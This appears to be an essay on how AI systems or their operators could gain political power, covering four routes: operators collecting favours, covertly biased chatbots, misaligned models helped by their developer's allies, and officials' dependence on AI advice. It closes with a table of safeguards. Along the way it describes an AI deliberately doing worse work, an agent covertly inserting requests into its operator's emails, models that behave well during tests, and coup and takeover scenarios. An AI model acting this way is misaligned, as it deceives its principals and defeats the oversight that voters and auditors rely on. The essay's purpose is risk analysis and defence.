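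Memory is a smaller problem, because an agent can keep notes in files that a later model reads. But the operator or the campaign usually controls those files and can delete them.

Getting the credit is harder. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports an experiment in which bots that helped others gained less trust than people who did. The member in the invented case would probably thank the engineer or the founder before the software.

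Above all, current agents lack the freedom to withhold help. If a model refused to draft the member's messages until she struck a clause from a bill, her staff would assume it was broken. The company would fix or replace it, and a competitor would be glad to take over the account. A model could instead punish her by doing slightly worse work, which would be harder to catch, but a punishment she doesn't notice can't persuade her to do anything.

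An AI agent could more easily call in a favour owed to its operator than one owed to the agent itself. Suppose a company lets an agent handle its routine correspondence with congressional offices. The agent could add a request to an email, and a member's staff would have no reason to doubt that the company wanted it. The agent would not need a reputation of its own, but this would work only if the company did not find out, and a staffer might soon mention the request to one of the company's lobbyists.

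Future AI systems may be better placed to call in favours. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) mentions the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves. A system with its own money, customers and computers could withdraw its support from a politician without anyone's permission, and she might take its requests as seriously as a company's.

An AI system could also gain power through politics without being owed favours itself. There are at least four possible routes, which depend on favours to very different degrees.

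### An operator collects favours

A company could help many candidates and ask those who win for contracts or lighter regulation. If enough agreed, it could sell its AI systems more widely and with fewer restrictions, then use the profits to help more candidates. The company would gain power this way, but its AI systems would gain some only if they later acted against the company or if people gave them more decisions to make.

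This route is most likely to fail when the company asks for a favour that would hurt the politician. Donors get meetings, and campaign suppliers in Brazil got contracts, but American politicians have shown little willingness to repay help with votes that hurt them. The company would also have to start again with each new group of politicians. This route depends on favours more than any of the others, and there is good evidence that it could produce small gains but little evidence that it could produce large ones.

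A company's leaders might want much more than contracts. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the extreme case, in which a few people, or even one, use AI to seize control of a country. They assume AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. They start by noting that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A leader who could replace these people with obedient AI systems would no longer need to win them over.

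The report identifies three risk factors. Institutions could use AI workers that obey only the institution's leader. AI systems could have hidden loyalties that testers fail to detect. And a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at designing weapons, hacking or planning strategy. Any of these could help a head of state, a general or the chief executive of an AI company gain power.

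Favours matter less in this account than in almost any ordinary account of political power. Chris Uba could attack the governor of Anambra only because the police cooperated, apparently with protection from above. Someone who controlled enough military robots would not need the police or their protectors. Getting that control would be the hardest part, because armed forces have good reasons to test autonomous systems carefully and buy them from more than one supplier.

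Politicians could still be useful in the early stages. They can approve a military contract, relax an inspection or put all advanced AI development into one national project. Forethought mentions that a leading developer might lobby for restrictions on its competitors to keep its lead. A politician who owed the company a favour might support such restrictions, but so might one who sincerely thought a single project would be safer. The report makes a plausible case that such a coup could happen, but its scenarios illustrate what future AI might make possible. They don't measure how much a politician's favour would add.

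### An AI system campaigns for its operator

An operator could instruct its AI system to help a candidate, openly through a campaign's text messages or secretly through a chatbot that millions of people already use. If the system changed enough votes for the candidate to win, the operator could ask for a favour or benefit from having someone in office who already agreed with it.

Secret campaigning is more worrying. Some people who work on AI safety argue that a few insiders could bias a company's model during an election. The insiders might act on their own, or a politician might win the company over with promises of contracts or threats of hostile regulation. The bias could be hard to detect because companies do most of their testing before release and outsiders can't see private conversations. By the time anyone proved it, the winner might have appointed judges for life. After the election,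 the same people argue, the company and the new government could form a close relationship with little supervision.

The weakest part of this scenario is the number of votes a chatbot could move. If the eight-week experiment with a steered chatbot is any guide, such a chatbot would move a state's margin by about 0.7 points if a third of the state's voters used it, though this estimate is very uncertain. Some states have decided recent presidential elections by less than that, so a steered chatbot could change the result of a very close race, but nobody could count on it to do so in an ordinary one.

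This route does not need a favour, because the election result may be all the insiders want. If they do want repayment, they have to tell the candidate their secret, and both sides would then have to keep it. But if she recruited the insiders by threatening their company, she has the leverage. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 shows that such a threat would be credible.

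### A misaligned system benefits from its developer's friends

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals differ from those its developer intended, could benefit from favours that its developer collected for ordinary commercial reasons. In the invented case, the company wants to avoid paying for outside tests, and the member strikes the requirement. The company then releases a model with a dangerous flaw that the tests would have found. The model can benefit from the favour even if it has no information about the member.

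How much the member's favour raises the risk depends on how many of the flaws missed by the company would have been caught by outside tests. To use invented numbers, suppose a new model has a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, and the company's own checks catch 70 percent of such flaws. Without outside tests, the chance of a flawed release is 3 percent. If outside tests would have caught half of what the company missed, the chance with those tests is 1.5 percent, so the favour doubles the risk. If they would have caught only a tenth, the favour raises the risk from 2.7 to 3 percent.

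The weakest assumption is therefore that the safeguard politicians removed would have worked. A model that could recognise a test and behave well during it might pass anyway. The amendment would then have made little difference to safety, however useful it was to the company.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a fuller account of what could follow. He considers AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. His argument has six premises:

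1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
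6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be.

In April 2021 he put the chance that all six would come true at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent. He stresses that these are rough personal estimates.

Carlsmith gives a long list of ways in which a power-seeking AI system might gain influence. Some are political, such as lobbying, regulatory capture and help for political candidates. Others include hacking, making money and getting more computing power. He offers these as examples and warns that a system that seeks power may fail to get it. Favours owed by politicians could therefore help such a system, but his argument does not depend on them.

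Favours could matter more at the stage Carlsmith calls correction. He thinks people may notice early failures and respond with product recalls, new laws and international agreements, and that this could be enough to avert a catastrophe. A developer with many friends in the legislature could delay that response, even if it had no wish to help its misaligned system. If a first incident embarrassed the company but did not seriously alarm politicians, the company might call in its favours and they might agree to help.

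This is the most plausible way for ordinary political favours to help an AI system gain power, because nobody has to feel indebted to a machine or intend the result. But the evidence is indirect. Companies lobby against rules, and some politicians do small favours for their supporters, though no record yet connects such a favour to an AI system that escaped control. A serious incident would also make it much more politically damaging to protect the company, which would sharply raise c in the repayment condition, and even a grateful member might abandon the company.

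### Officials depend on AI advice

Officials could also come to rely on AI without owing anyone anything. A legislator's staff might start by asking a model to summarise bills, and later ask it which amendments to support and have it write the text. After a few years, the office might have nobody left who can do the work or spot a mistake. In the invented case, the member could strike the testing requirement because she read in a model's summary that it was expensive and ineffective. Nobody would have asked her to, and she might never have heard of the company that made the model.

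Kulveit and colleagues describe this as one part of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over society without any AI system making a coordinated attempt to take power. Politicians might still appear to make decisions while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what existing law meant. The people affected would find the resulting rules increasingly hard to understand or challenge.

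Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. They compare a future state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which needs its citizens' money less and may listen to them less. Competition would push governments and companies to keep replacing people with AI, since those that refused might fall behind.

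Favours would lose much of their value in such a world. A company might spend years helping legislators win elections, then find that AI systems in government departments now made most of the decisions it cared about. The legislators might be willing to return the favour but have little power to do so.

The least plausible step in this scenario is that officials who use AI advice become unable to question it. Their offices can ask two competing models the same question, hire an expert, or notice that a recommendation would anger voters. Bad advice would also not give power to any particular AI system or company if it pushed officials in different directions. The danger is greatest if most officials use similar models with the same bias, or if they can no longer judge the answers.

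Flattery could make officials less careful. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The participants were ordinary users, and politicians may be better at recognising flattery or more used to it. A flattering AI adviser would also tend to tell an official who supports AI testing that the tests are a good idea, so it could make officials dependent on it without steering them all towards the same policy.

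Kulveit and colleagues support their case with economic and historical comparisons but do not measure how much officials rely on AI now. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress in 2026 has so far given little reason to doubt that assumption, but fast progress alone does not show that officials will stop checking what they read.

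Dependence is nevertheless the route with the fewest political obstacles. It needs no secret plan or unpopular vote, and it can survive a change of party. An AI system with its own goals could exploit it, and so could the company that controls the system, if it were willing to slant the advice.

### Safeguards for each route

Researchers have proposed several safeguards against these dangers, though few had campaign favours in mind. The table matches the main safeguards to the four routes.

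| Route | Does it need a favour? | Most relevant safeguards | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator collects favours | Yes | Disclosure of help, shared access to tools | An unwritten promise |
| An AI system campaigns for its operator | No, though one may follow | Rules against partisan use, audits after release | A bias that auditors do not test for |
| A misaligned system benefits from its developer's friends | The developer does, the system does not | Independent audits | A system that behaves well during tests |
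| Officials depend on AI advice | No | Several providers, human experts | Errors that all the models share |

Forethought asks AI developers to disclose what their models can do, how the models are supposed to behave and how the company is using its computing power. To expose favours, disclosure would also have to cover campaign help such as discounts, early access and borrowed staff. Peter Kyle's entry in the British register of interests, for example, listed the employee he borrowed from Faculty. With such disclosures, voters and reporters could compare the help with what the politician did later, though they would still have to work out the politician's reasons.

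Shared access reduces leverage more directly, as the rival tool did in the worked example. Forethought also recommends giving several independent groups access to powerful AI, though its aim is to stop a few people from having capabilities that nobody else can match. Sharing AI that can design weapons would create its own dangers, but that objection is much weaker for software that drafts campaign messages.

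Rules for legitimate use could forbid partisan work by AI systems that people expect to be neutral. Forethought proposes such a rule for governments' AI, along with a limit on how much of the military's AI any one person may direct. A company could train its public chatbot to refuse secret instructions to favour a candidate. This would help against a rogue employee, but a chief executive might be able to have the chatbot retrained. Outside auditors would therefore need to keep testing it after its release, especially before an election, using long, untidy conversations like those real voters have.

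Audits for dangerous flaws protect against a misaligned system only if auditors can work without the developer's permission and politicians can't easily repeal the audit requirement. The auditors also need good methods, because an audit that a deceptive model can pass may make things worse. The company and its supporters in Congress could cite the result as proof that no further rules are needed.

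Dependence on AI advice is harder to prevent. Forethought recommends technical expertise within the government and the legislature, and several suppliers for important systems. A legislator with her own experts could check a model's summary of a bill, and a department with two suppliers could replace one of them. Kulveit and colleagues, who are more pessimistic, write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI system do what its designers want would not be enough. People who review AI decisions may also need more AI to understand those decisions.

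All of these safeguards need political support, which a supplier can use favours to weaken. In the invented case, the testing requirement that the company asks the member to remove is an audit. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could dismantle many protections on the way to seizing power, but thinks some would be hard for one person to remove. Spreading the requirements across federal law, state laws and government purchasing contracts would also make them harder to remove. Even if the company won over the member and her whole committee, it would still have to pass the tests.
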